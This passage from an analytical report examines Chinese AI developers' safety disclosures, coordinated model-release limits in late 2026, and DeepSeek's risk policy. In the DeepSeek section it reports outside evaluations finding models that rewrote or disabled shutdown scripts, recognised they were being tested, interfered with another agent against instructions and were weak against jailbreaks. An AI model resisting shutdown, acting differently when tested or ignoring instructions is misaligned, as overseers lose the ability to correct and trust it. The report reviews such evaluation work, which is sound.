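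Outsiders can check part of the M4 account. Cryptographers can examine any scheme that MiniMax names, and testers can try to restore the restricted abilities with a little extra training. The choice of recipients is harder to interpret. If MiniMax worried only about misuse, a trusted laboratory in Singapore or Britain would be as suitable as one in Beijing. Giving access only to Chinese institutions also fits the restrictions on foreign access that regulators were reportedly considering in July.

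### Testing that nobody publishes

A developer can test a model thoroughly and publish nothing, as China Economic Review acknowledges. Chinese firms certainly do some of this, since they run thousands of test questions for their filings and rarely publish the scores. MiniMax's findings about M4 came from benchmark evaluations and the training process, so the company had the means to detect dangerous abilities internally. Zhipu's assessments by unnamed outside teams are another example.

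The state also publishes inspection results without naming the firms. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* that the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau published the results of a year of police inspections on 6 December 2026. More than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data. More than 200 AI services had failed to put in place the cybersecurity protections that the law requires. The bureau didn't reveal how many companies it had inspected.

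Firms have understandable reasons not to publish test results. No Chinese rule requires it, and few competitors do it. The tests for filing include questions about the most sensitive subjects in Chinese politics, so a company that published its question bank, or the share its model got wrong, would draw attention to political failures. Results on weapons or hacking could help an attacker. The first firm to admit a problem may attract inspectors while its rivals escape notice. Small companies may also prefer to spend the time on their next model.

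These reasons are strongest for political content and weakest for frontier risk. MiniMax described what M4 could do without explaining how to do it. A developer that fears helping attackers can likewise keep its methods secret and still publish which dangers it tested for, when, and whether the results changed the release. Firms also do most of their known private testing for filings that hardly cover frontier risk. Until 2026 there was very little sign, public or leaked, that Chinese developers were testing for abilities such as hacking before release, although a lack of leaks from small companies is not strong evidence that they weren't.

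Readers also can't assume that undisclosed results are good. The police inspected models and services that had already gone through official registration, and still found problems at most of the companies. The leading developers may not have been among those companies, but the finding weakens the case for trusting compliance that outsiders can't see.

The state may eventually provide some of the missing results. By July 2026, Chinese authorities had started building a safety benchmark for large models (Chen 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). It covers data leaks and hallucinations (false answers that a model presents as fact), among other concerns. If the authorities publish scores by model name, readers will be able to compare firms on those subjects for the first time, but they may instead follow CAICT's practice of keeping bad scores anonymous.

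### American firms by the same yardstick

There is no American count equivalent to the 857 releases, so the two countries can't be compared on this measure. Google and Meta have also released many small models, and counting all of them would produce a low percentage too. Frameworks and outside reviews are easier to compare.

All five American companies in the index signed the Seoul commitments and have published safety frameworks. This is partly because of legislation, since the companies published fuller versions as deadlines under American and European laws approached. Publishing a framework because the law requires it is as weak a sign of concern about safety in America as in China. The frameworks are still useful because outsiders can compare them with what the companies do.

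Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous thresholds, in some cases because competitors might not pause. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and the company told the index's staff that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. xAI has a published framework, but the reviewers saw no sign of a meaningful safety team. Its overall grade was lower than that of Zhipu, which has no framework. A published framework can therefore be as weak a signal as a signed commitment.

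American firms have also made vague promises to their own government. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies on what they had disclosed about commitments that sixteen firms, most of them American, made from July 2023 onwards. Some companies scored 0% on one of the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they are meeting their public commitments, in a form that others can verify. The CAICT summaries of July 2025 would not meet that standard, nor would much of what the White House signatories published.

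The best American disclosures are still well ahead of the Chinese ones, and they draw harsher criticism as a result. Anthropic published a risk report concluding that, as of July 2026, the danger of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR reviewed that part of the report in October, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

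METR's review is relevant to the defence of private testing because METR had access to a company's unpublished evidence and found it less reassuring than the published evidence. That company has the highest grade in the index. Chinese developers may be different, but none has yet let an outside group make the same comparison and publish its conclusions. Zhipu could start by naming the teams that assessed its models' high-risk abilities and letting them publish their findings.

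## When several firms say the same thing at once

In early December 2026, five leading Chinese developers seemed to become more careful at the same time. Ma reported in Global Times that MiniMax and DeepSeek had tightened the release terms for their strongest models, and that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reportedly set new restrictions too. A government order would explain this, but so would a danger that all five noticed, or one firm copying another. Each explanation leaves different evidence, and a reader can often rule one out using only public dates and wording.

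### Five explanations

Officials may have instructed the firms, or the firms may have guessed what officials would soon want and acted on that. A shared event, such as a cyberattack or a jump in what models can do, may have given each firm its own reason to act. One firm may have moved first, and its rivals may have copied it. Foreign laws or customers may also have demanded the change.

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Exceptions | State media |
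|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Within days of a meeting, or on the date a rule takes effect | The same phrases in the same order, or vague excuses | Few, mostly firms outside the group that officials called in | Fast and uniform, often naming the convening body |
| Anticipation | Weeks or months after a speech, draft or leak | Official vocabulary, but a different version at each firm | Firms with little to gain or lose from officials | Approving, with stress on the firms' own initiative |
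| Shared event | Soon after the event, with foreign firms moving too | The technical danger, in specific terms | Firms that the event doesn't affect | Follows the event, or ignores the firms |
| Imitation | One leader, then followers at intervals | Close to the leader's | Firms that don't compete with the leader | Little until there is a trend to report |
| Foreign law or customers | Near a foreign deadline, ban or contract | Foreign legal terms, often in English first | Firms with no sales abroad | Quiet, or critical of the foreign pressure |

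Two past episodes have fairly clear causes. ByteDance and Alibaba ended their custom agent features on the day the rule on human-like AI took effect, which suggests they were following instructions. In 2021, Tencent and Alibaba both used the "common prosperity" slogan for their pledges but chose different dates and sums, so they seem more likely to have been anticipating what the government wanted.

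Companies that copy each other for commercial reasons can appear to be responding to regulation. On 18 March 2026 MiniMax launched its M2.7 model without releasing the weights, a first for the company. According to CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades* (2026), it was following Zhipu's lead. MiniMax had listed its shares in Hong Kong two months earlier, and it is easier to charge for a model that customers can't download. Chinese officials also discussed restricting models in 2026, which could be mistaken for the cause, but the known discussions began about three months after the launch.

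American firms also make joint statements, sometimes after a request from their government. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) gives a timeline of one case. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate switch to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, citing undisclosed discoveries by AI companies. Two days later the Financial Times reported that the NSA had asked the leading laboratories to pause their research on breaking codes and leave it to small teams that work with the agency. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced limits on access to their findings and more safeguards on their models. The companies faced a shared event and a government request within three days, so an outsider can't tell which mattered more. The dates don't depend on Grubbs's opinion, but he has a reason to emphasise the agency's part, because he is an academic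 cryptographer who fears that the limits will let the NSA strangle independent research.

Public dissent is harder to use as evidence in China than in America. When Washington restricted a frontier model, 100 cybersecurity experts signed an open letter against the decision, The Next Web reports. Chinese experts who disagree with their government's restrictions are more likely to complain in private, so their public silence doesn't show that everyone received an order.

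### What gives the state influence over a firm

Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, describe how the Chinese state deals with private AI firms as an investor, regulator and buyer. The two law scholars, in Hong Kong and Singapore, drew on corporate constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents, and did case studies of firms including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Huawei.

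They found that, as an investor, the state usually holds a minority stake. Board seats and preferred shares give it some say over strategy, while managers, often the founders, run the business. As a regulator, the central government sets goals, and local governments encourage firms to pursue them, more through subsidies, tax breaks and grants than through strict enforcement. Firms also help shape the rules. As a buyer, the state tightly controls what firms may do with government data, so firms often develop products with public, synthetic or proprietary data instead.

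The state also convenes companies, and this role matters most for joint statements. A ministry can invite ten companies to a meeting without owning shares in any of them or citing a law. Officials can hint at what they want, and companies that depend on them for approvals, contracts or subsidies will probably listen. Invitations are also a reward. MiniMax's founder has met China's premier, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier*, and a company given that honour has more to lose by ignoring a later hint.

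Convening also leaves the fewest documents. Shareholdings appear in company records and purchases in procurement notices, but a meeting may produce only a photograph and a short official summary. Cheng and Lim's sources are therefore weakest on convening, the channel most likely to produce matching statements. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that they don't capture every form of state influence. They also set out to complicate the common picture of Chinese AI governance as command and control, and contracts and constitutions tend to record negotiated arrangements. The case studies they name don't include DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax or Moonshot.

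The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party took the opposite emphasis in a report published on 20 November 2026. The committees' Republican chairmen write in the foreword that Chinese AI developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". Their evidence includes a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and the state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing that help developers keep operating despite heavy losses.

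The chairmen designed their inquiry to warn American companies against using Chinese models. They took documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and consulted American AI developers, security executives and federal agencies. These sources know why Americans adopt Chinese models, but have little direct knowledge of what Chinese ministries tell founders. Part of the evidence is classified, so outsiders can't evaluate it. The chairmen also treat open release as a deliberate state strategy, then cite reports that Beijing may restrict access as a sign of how harmful dependence could become. If both opening and restricting models count as evidence of state strategy, no release decision could be evidence against it.

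Despite their different tones, both accounts describe state money in private firms, and neither argument depends on the state owning a majority. They disagree about how often the state uses its influence to give orders. The House report makes a good case that Beijing could get most developers to sign or say something if it insisted, and Cheng and Lim make a good case that it usually has other ways to get what it wants. Neither account shows whether officials insisted in a particular month.

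Foreign research on Chinese messaging has a similar slant. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, lists international signalling on AI safety among five ways China carries out its AI strategy. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence operations, paid for the report. The funding doesn't make the report wrong, but research on state guidance will give less attention to what firms do for their own reasons.

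### September 2026: the call for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, as did Elon Musk, according to Axios. China's Foreign Ministry and state media rejected the idea. In mid-September Global Times warned in a headline that the executives' calls "actually pose real risks".

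It is hard to find statements on the subject that Chinese developers made in those weeks. Zhipu's August report to investors came just before, and the Wuzhen panel with DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax some weeks after, but neither was a response to Amodei. It would therefore be a mistake to write that Chinese AI companies rejected a slowdown. The Foreign Ministry and newspapers rejected one, and foreign readers can easily attribute their position to the companies.

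The companies may have stayed silent because officials told them to leave a diplomatic question to the Foreign Ministry, or because they worked out for themselves that they should. They also had little to gain from speaking. A founder who supported the call would have contradicted the ministry, while one who attacked it would have worried foreign customers.

How surprising the silence is depends on how often founders talk about frontier risk. Suppose each of nine founders has a 5% chance of saying something public about it in an ordinary fortnight. All nine would then stay silent about 63% of the time without anyone telling them to. If a big foreign story like Amodei's raised each founder's chance to 20%, all nine would stay silent only 13% of the time, and their silence would need some explanation. These numbers are invented and assume that founders decide independently, but 5% seems closer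 to the truth than 20%, since SemiAnalysis found that five of nine founders had never spoken about the subject.

Similar statements from several firms would have been more informative. State newspapers can find an executive to quote quickly when they want one, as Global Times did with SenseTime's Xu Li on the day of Xi's July speech. Amodei returned to the subject on 6 December, arguing that American firms should pause only as part of a global move that included China. In Ma's article two days later, the scholar Liu Wei replied that this way of thinking makes security a tool in a zero-sum contest. Ma quoted no employee of MiniMax or DeepSeek about Amodei, and neither company had publicly joined the argument, but the article used their new release limits as evidence that Chinese firms were already responsible.

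### Late 2026: limits on powerful models

The second case has better dates, at least for some of the firms.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June and early July | Chinese ministries meet technology firms about restricting overseas access to advanced models |
| 7 July | Reuters reports the meetings |
| August | Zhipu tells investors that only verified security researchers and institutions get its most sensitive cyber capabilities |
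| 20 November | MiniMax publishes code-breaking research by an internal model that it keeps to itself |
| Late November | Zhipu launches GLM-5.4 and holds back the weights for "safety hardening" |
| 2 December | The NSA issues its warning about encryption |
| 3 December | MiniMax launches M4 with some abilities restricted; DeepSeek publishes its risk policy |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic announce their limits |
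| 8 December | Global Times reports the Chinese limits as a trend |

Reports differ even on M4's launch date. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) puts it on 4 December, but ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026), a Chinese technology report, was online shortly before midnight on 3 December. When events are only days apart and their order matters, the earliest Chinese report is worth finding.

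The best evidence for a government instruction is the Reuters story *Exclusive-Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026), which relied on three unnamed people familiar with the talks. The Commerce Ministry led the meetings, and officials from the state planning commission attended, as did companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Two of the three people said the participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and more open ones. Only one mentioned making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under national security law, and possible limits on who may fund start-ups. Officials were still debating the scope, and the limits might apply only to future models or never take effect. Many outlets carried the report, including The Straits Times (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*,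 2026), but they all depend on the same three people.

Part of MiniMax's policy resembles what officials were discussing. According to Ma, the company will give the restricted abilities of M4 only to a limited number of compliant *domestic* research institutions. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system, which Potkin found in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Basic open-source tools would need a simple filing, more advanced ones would need a security review, and developers would have to withhold the most sensitive models from the public or restrict them to use within China. MiniMax in effect applied the top tier to part of M4.

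The rest of the policy doesn't fit. According to ifanr, MiniMax planned to open M4's weights within weeks, after which anyone abroad could download the model. A rule against overseas access to the best Chinese models would forbid that. The aims also differ. The July talks were about keeping foreigners from getting Chinese technology, whereas MiniMax was describing abilities that could help an attacker anywhere. Alibaba also didn't act as if it had received an order. It attended the meetings, but on 3 November its Qwen leader, Liu Dayiheng, publicly argued against sorting models by ability and restricting the strongest. He probably wouldn't have done so if officials had already decided on that approach.

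Anticipation of a rule explains the firms' behavior better than instruction does. The day after the Reuters story, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that a regulatory change might be imminent. Xi spoke about loss of control nine days later, and a contributor to DigiChina's forum mentioned possible restrictions on Chinese open models. Firms trying to get ahead of a rule would each devise their own version over several months, which is roughly what happened. Zhipu restricted access to verified researchers in August, MiniMax restricted it to domestic institutions in December, and DeepSeek wrote a tiered policy.

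**Did an event prompt it?** MiniMax had a reason of its own, because on 20 November it published its research on the internal model, MIM. According to CoinLab, MIM found new flaws in several encryption schemes, made theoretical attacks practical, and solved 55 of 94 unsolved problems in a public code-breaking challenge. MiniMax stressed that the schemes were competition and research designs, not standards in wide use. It published the attack code but not the model, and qualified researchers can request access by email. CoinLab is a cryptocurrency news site that relies on other outlets for much of this, so the details need checking against MiniMax's own post.

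MiniMax had already decided to keep MIM internal by the time the NSA issued its warning 12 days later, so the warning can't have caused that decision. The warning is also unlikely to have caused the changes to M4, which came a day after it, although it may have affected how prominently MiniMax described them. Other events in the autumn gave Chinese developers reasons to worry about blame. According to the House report, the American standards agency NIST called Zhipu's newest model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Citing public accounts, the report also says an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean financial institutions.

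When Potkin was writing in July, Anthropic's Mythos was available only to some "trusted" American organisations. MiniMax's plan to limit access to domestic institutions looks much like a Chinese version of that. Because MiniMax may have been copying a rival, the domestic condition is weaker evidence of official pressure than it first appears. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that officials' wishes shaped MiniMax's policy, and that a firm under such influence would choose domestic institutions 70% of the time. If other firms would do so only 10% of the time, the condition raises the estimate to about 88%. If other firms would do so 35% of the time, through imitation or convenience, the estimate rises only to 67%.

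**Did foreign law or customers demand it?** Foreign pressure is the weakest explanation for MiniMax's decision. Foreign buyers might welcome a model that is harder to misuse, but they gain nothing from a condition that excludes foreign researchers. Talks between the United States and China don't explain much either. The two governments announced a dialogue on AI in September, and Trump said after meeting Xi in November that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", as Thorbecke describes. MiniMax's findings, as Ma relays them, are about cryptographic schemes and sandbox escapes and don't mention diplomacy or guardrails. It was Ma who put the dialogue and the companies' limits in the same article.

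The phrase "self-initiated" doesn't show whether officials were involved either. It comes from Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and neither MiniMax nor DeepSeek used it in the article. A state newspaper arguing with Anthropic has reason to print it whether or not officials were involved. Chinese associations also use "self-discipline" for pledges that a ministry's institute helped write.

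The evidence for the remaining firms is too thin to test. Ma gives no dates, models or wording for the restrictions at Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot, and qualifies the claim with "reportedly". Until someone compares those firms' notices with MiniMax's, the evidence for a trend comes from three firms, one of which, Zhipu, Ma doesn't mention.

### What would settle it

| Inference | Confidence | What would settle it |
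|---|---|---|
| Officials discussed limits on overseas access in mid-2026 | High | A ministry notice, or a new entry in China's catalogue of restricted technology exports |
| MiniMax's own test results helped to cause the limits on M4 | Fairly high | Dated results from before and after the changes |
| Officials' wishes shaped the condition that recipients be domestic | Somewhat better than even | The eligibility rules, or a refusal to a foreign laboratory that cites a law |
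| MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot coordinated their limits | Low | The other three firms' notices, then minutes or messages from a joint meeting |
| Talks with the United States led to the limits | Low | A list of agreed measures that involves companies |
| Chinese developers opposed the September call for a slowdown | Low | A dated statement by a developer, or a leaked instruction about what to say |

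Outsiders can produce some of this evidence. A cryptographer in Singapore or Britain could email MiniMax to ask for access and publish the reply. MiniMax, Zhipu, Alibaba and Tencent are all listed in Hong Kong, so a formal ban that cost them significant foreign revenue should appear in their announcements to shareholders. An informal request from an official may never become public unless someone at the meeting talks to a reporter, as three people did in July.

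## A full reading: DeepSeek from pledge to risk policy

In two years DeepSeek signed the official pledge, sent researchers to Wuzhen, paid for an outside assessment of one of its models and published a risk policy, so a reader can try every step on it. It helps to read the evidence in date order, because anyone who already knows about the December 2026 policy may see signs of it in everything earlier.

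### The pledge and the disclosures of September 2025

DeepSeek signed the AIIA commitments of December 2024. By the earlier arithmetic, that raises the estimated chance that it takes frontier risk seriously from 30% to only about 32.5%, and nothing about its case justifies a bigger change. The company also helped draft TC260's 2025 standard for generative AI, which has no tests for frontier risk.

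On 1 September 2025 DeepSeek published *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, a short explanation of how its models work and learn. China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect the same day, so the document was probably part of complying with them. DeepSeek wrote that it wanted to protect users' right to know and to reduce the risks of "improper use of the model". Because the guide is for ordinary users, "improper use" most likely means trusting a wrong answer. The document shouldn't change a reader's estimate.

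That month the South China Morning Post also reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of its models' frontier risks. Chang and Hsiao report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that the scope and timing were unknown and that nobody could get a comment from the company. If the story is true, the evaluation is better evidence than the signature, because no Chinese rule required it. But a company may welcome a leak about its own diligence, and the results are still secret. *Indicator Risk Governance* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) found no public safety framework from DeepSeek as of November 2025.

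### Chen Deli's warning at Wuzhen

On 7 November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, shared the main stage at Wuzhen with the heads of five other Hangzhou companies. Chinese media call the six companies the "six little dragons". According to a Reuters report republished by TechCentral, he was asked about DeepSeek's success and how its open-source approach would help AI progress. He answered that AI would be a great help in the short term but could threaten jobs within five to ten years. Within ten to twenty years it could take over the rest of human work, and technology companies would then need to act as society's "defender". He said he was extremely positive about the technology but negative about its effect on society. DIGITIMES's *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability* reports that he also wanted companies to disclose which professions were likely to disappear.

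State media described the event differently. The broadcaster CGTN's *Chinas 'Six Little Dragons of AI' hold their first group dialogue* (Wang, 2025) opened with thought-controlled prosthetics and outdoor robots, and put employment last in a list of challenges. Science and Technology Daily (2025) described a new consensus among the six companies' founders that open collaboration was central to their strategies, although DeepSeek's founder wasn't there, as Geopolitechs reported in *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025). China Youth Daily (中国青年报) introduced Chen under a heading about open-source co-creation driving innovation. A reader of these three state media reports would probably have taken Chen for an advocate of open source with a passing concern about jobs.

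The warning almost certainly didn't come from an official script. The columnist Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, wrote that it touched on a topic Beijing has spent years trying to bury. Chen also raised it in reply to a question that invited him to praise his employer. So DeepSeek lets at least some of its people speak frankly on a state-arranged stage. Chen said very little about frontier risk, though. Unemployment is a different problem from cyberattacks or loss of control, and "defender" doesn't commit DeepSeek to anything.

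In the 2024 pledge, firms promised to name a leader for AI safety. Earlier in 2025, DeepSeek had sent its head of AI governance, Wu Shaoqing, to a panel on ethical guard rails in Hangzhou, according to tech360.tv (2025). A named person with that job title is modest evidence that somebody at DeepSeek was doing this work.

### V4 and two employees

The test suggested earlier for a pledge is to look at the firm's next major model. DeepSeek released R1 only weeks after signing, which is a fair excuse. V4 is harder to excuse because its first version is dated 24 April 2026, sixteen months after the signature, and DeepSeek launched it without safety documentation. DeepSeek still had not published a framework in June.

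That should lower the estimate only slightly, because hardly any Chinese releases include safety results and the 2025 leak suggests that DeepSeek may test in private.

On 13 September 2026, DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu published an essay on his personal WeChat blog. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates long passages of it. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes models run fast on chips, and he expected AI to match him at it within a year. He saw two possible futures. One was communism, which he stopped describing because he worried about the censors. The other was the world of the video game Cyberpunk 2077, in which a few companies keep the best AI to themselves. He wrote that he kept working because rivals would build the same models without him. He also compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

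The essay drew more than 100,000 views in two days. On 15 September Liu added that it expressed only his personal opinions and that he hadn't meant to attack Anthropic, according to the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026). As of 18 September, Zhang writes, DeepSeek had neither endorsed the essay nor asked Liu to remove it, and the state-owned outlet Yicai had covered it sympathetically.

Liu writes candidly about the race and the censors, which suggests he meant what he wrote. But the danger he fears is concentrated power, and his remedy is to give the strongest AI to everyone. Someone worried about criminals using downloaded models would want to restrict at least some abilities. China's Foreign Ministry was also rejecting Amodei's call for a slowdown that month, so attacking Anthropic carried little political risk. The essay is good evidence that some of DeepSeek's staff believe in open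 release, but it doesn't show how the company handles frontier risk. It makes the December policy more surprising, because DeepSeek then put conditions on open release, which Liu gives as his reason for working there.

Gao Xi spoke at Wuzhen on 3 November of limiting some models' abilities. Exactly a month later, DeepSeek listed removing dangerous capabilities among its options for a model that is too risky to release, which makes his remarks look better in hindsight. Press reports differed over whose work he meant, but he was probably describing work already under way at DeepSeek.

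### The Concordia AI assessment

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared on 26 November. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. The two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings.

The testers had only black-box access, meaning they could see the model's answers but not its internal workings. They tested five areas, with and without guardrails, which are extra filters that a provider runs around a model on its own servers. They compared the model with its April predecessor and with Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. They also checked whether the benchmark questions were in the model's training data and searched the logs for signs that it recognized it was being tested.

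| Area | What Concordia AI found |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit flaws; cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks; may make some dual-use laboratory work easier |
| Chemistry | Knows a great deal, but less than the strongest models tested |
| Manipulation | Covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's; it avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, but still less often than the other models |
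| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself; rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them |

The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open models in all five areas. It was weak at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. When attackers adapted their methods to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those guardrails.

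The 40% figure has attracted the most attention, but it is one of the least reliable. Concordia AI found that the model often recognised when it was being tested, particularly on two benchmarks, one of which measures resistance to shutdown. The true rate is higher than 40% if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, but could be lower if it treats an obvious test as a game.

Another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, provides a partial check. Its core members come from Tsinghua University, and in October it tested a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, without funding or special access from the company. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was coming. When testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. In a long task,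 it also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere. This model, too, often seemed to detect that it was being tested. The 39% and 40% figures are close only by coincidence, since the models and tests differed. But both groups found the tendency, and a plain instruction or a filter greatly reduced it.

On paper, the terms strongly protect Concordia AI's independence, and the finding about shutdown scripts isn't one that a company would choose to advertise. But DeepSeek chose the assessor, the model and the timing. Concordia AI also sells consulting to AI developers and might want more commissions like this one, an incentive that a fixed fee doesn't remove. It published the assessment fifteen weeks after the date in the model's name, so the results can't have influenced that release.

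### What DeepSeek promised on 3 December

A week later DeepSeek published a twelve-page document on its website, titled "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary". *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), published by the technology outlet Zhidx, is the fullest press account. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

For each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given release channel reduce the risk enough. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) gives the company's own example, which distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to.

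DeepSeek approves its hosted service and the release of weights separately. Before opening any weights, it will test the model without the server-side guardrails. It then sorts the model into one of three tiers in each of the four areas:

| Tier | How the model compares in that area | Conditions for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
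| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the leading closed ones | Analysis against red lines; safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; thought given to a phased release; approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No release, unless the analysis finds a safety margin below the red line and DeepSeek records it internally |

DeepSeek says it won't go ahead if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It may pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

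The comparison with rivals rests on marginal risk. If criminals can already download a stronger model, releasing a weaker one adds little danger. This is reasonable for any single release, but the threshold rises as companies release stronger open models. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on some dangerous skill and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is L2. If another company releases an open model that scores 75 half a year later, the same DeepSeek model becomes L1, though it is no safer than before. DeepSeek says it will record each release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. The cumulative contribution is the right quantity to watch, but DeepSeek hasn't said how a large cumulative figure would change a decision.

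Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 was below the best open-weight models in all five areas, so it would apparently be L1 throughout. DeepSeek could then release its weights without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, despite the shutdown scripts and the weak resistance to jailbreaks. Much depends on whether the tiers compare capability or overall risk, and the press accounts differ. 刘 and Yicai Global describe the tiers as comparing capabilities, while 程 describes L1 as lower risk, which might take the model's behaviour into account. The ordinary assessment could still catch these problems, but DeepSeek hasn't published a pass mark for it.

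Several other parts of the policy depend on trust. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and it doesn't promise to publish its safety-margin analyses, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The ethics committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek says it will keep the people who evaluate models separate from those who release them, but both groups work for the same management. It also says licences and acceptable-use terms cover the four dangers. But it releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which allows any use, so it will have to either add terms or rely on ones that downloaders can ignore.

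Still, this text is much more specific than the 2024 pledge. With its tiers, DeepSeek publicly tries to define the "appropriate" safety measures that signatories promised for open models.

### Where the wording comes from

Most of the policy's vocabulary doesn't come from Chinese official language. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reproduces the opening, in which DeepSeek cites a growing body of research on frontier general-purpose models and calls the danger "systemic risk" or "frontier risk". That passage has no slogan and doesn't quote any leader, whereas TC260 opened its September framework with a sentence from Xi's speech.

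| Element of the policy | Closest earlier text |
|---|---|
| "Systemic risk" from general-purpose models | The European Union's AI Act, which defines the term; also in the chair's statement at the July 2026 Shanghai conference, undefined |
| "High-impact" dual-use capabilities | The AI Act's "high-impact capabilities" |
| The four risk areas | The EU's Code of Practice, which has the same four but adds radiological and nuclear risks |
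| Capability and tendency as separate questions | The Code of Practice |
| Red lines | The framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Ethics committee of at least seven members | China's 2023 measures on ethics review in science and technology |
| Tiers set by comparison with rival models | No close match |

The Code of Practice is a voluntary text from July 2025 that helps developers comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's comparison in *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) explains that signatories look for sources of systemic risk in a model's capabilities and propensities, among other things. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) quotes passages that contain the phrase "high-impact dual-use capabilities".

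The European terms in DeepSeek's policy may have come through Concordia AI, so they don't show that DeepSeek wrote it for European regulators. Concordia AI had just used "systemic risk" in the title of its assessment and tested almost the same areas. The European AI Office had also chosen it as one of twenty organisations for a workshop on who should be allowed to evaluate such models. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek also cites the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory had been testing models against that framework for over a year, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) updated the results in February. DeepSeek could therefore have borrowed from a Chinese method that already resembled the European one.

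The committee is the element most shaped by Chinese regulation, and setting it up was mostly compliance. The 2023 measures set a minimum of seven members, with a chair and vice-chairs, and DeepSeek's committee follows this structure. The measures also call for members from outside the organisation, but press accounts of DeepSeek's committee mention outsiders only as occasional guests.

### Four explanations for the policy

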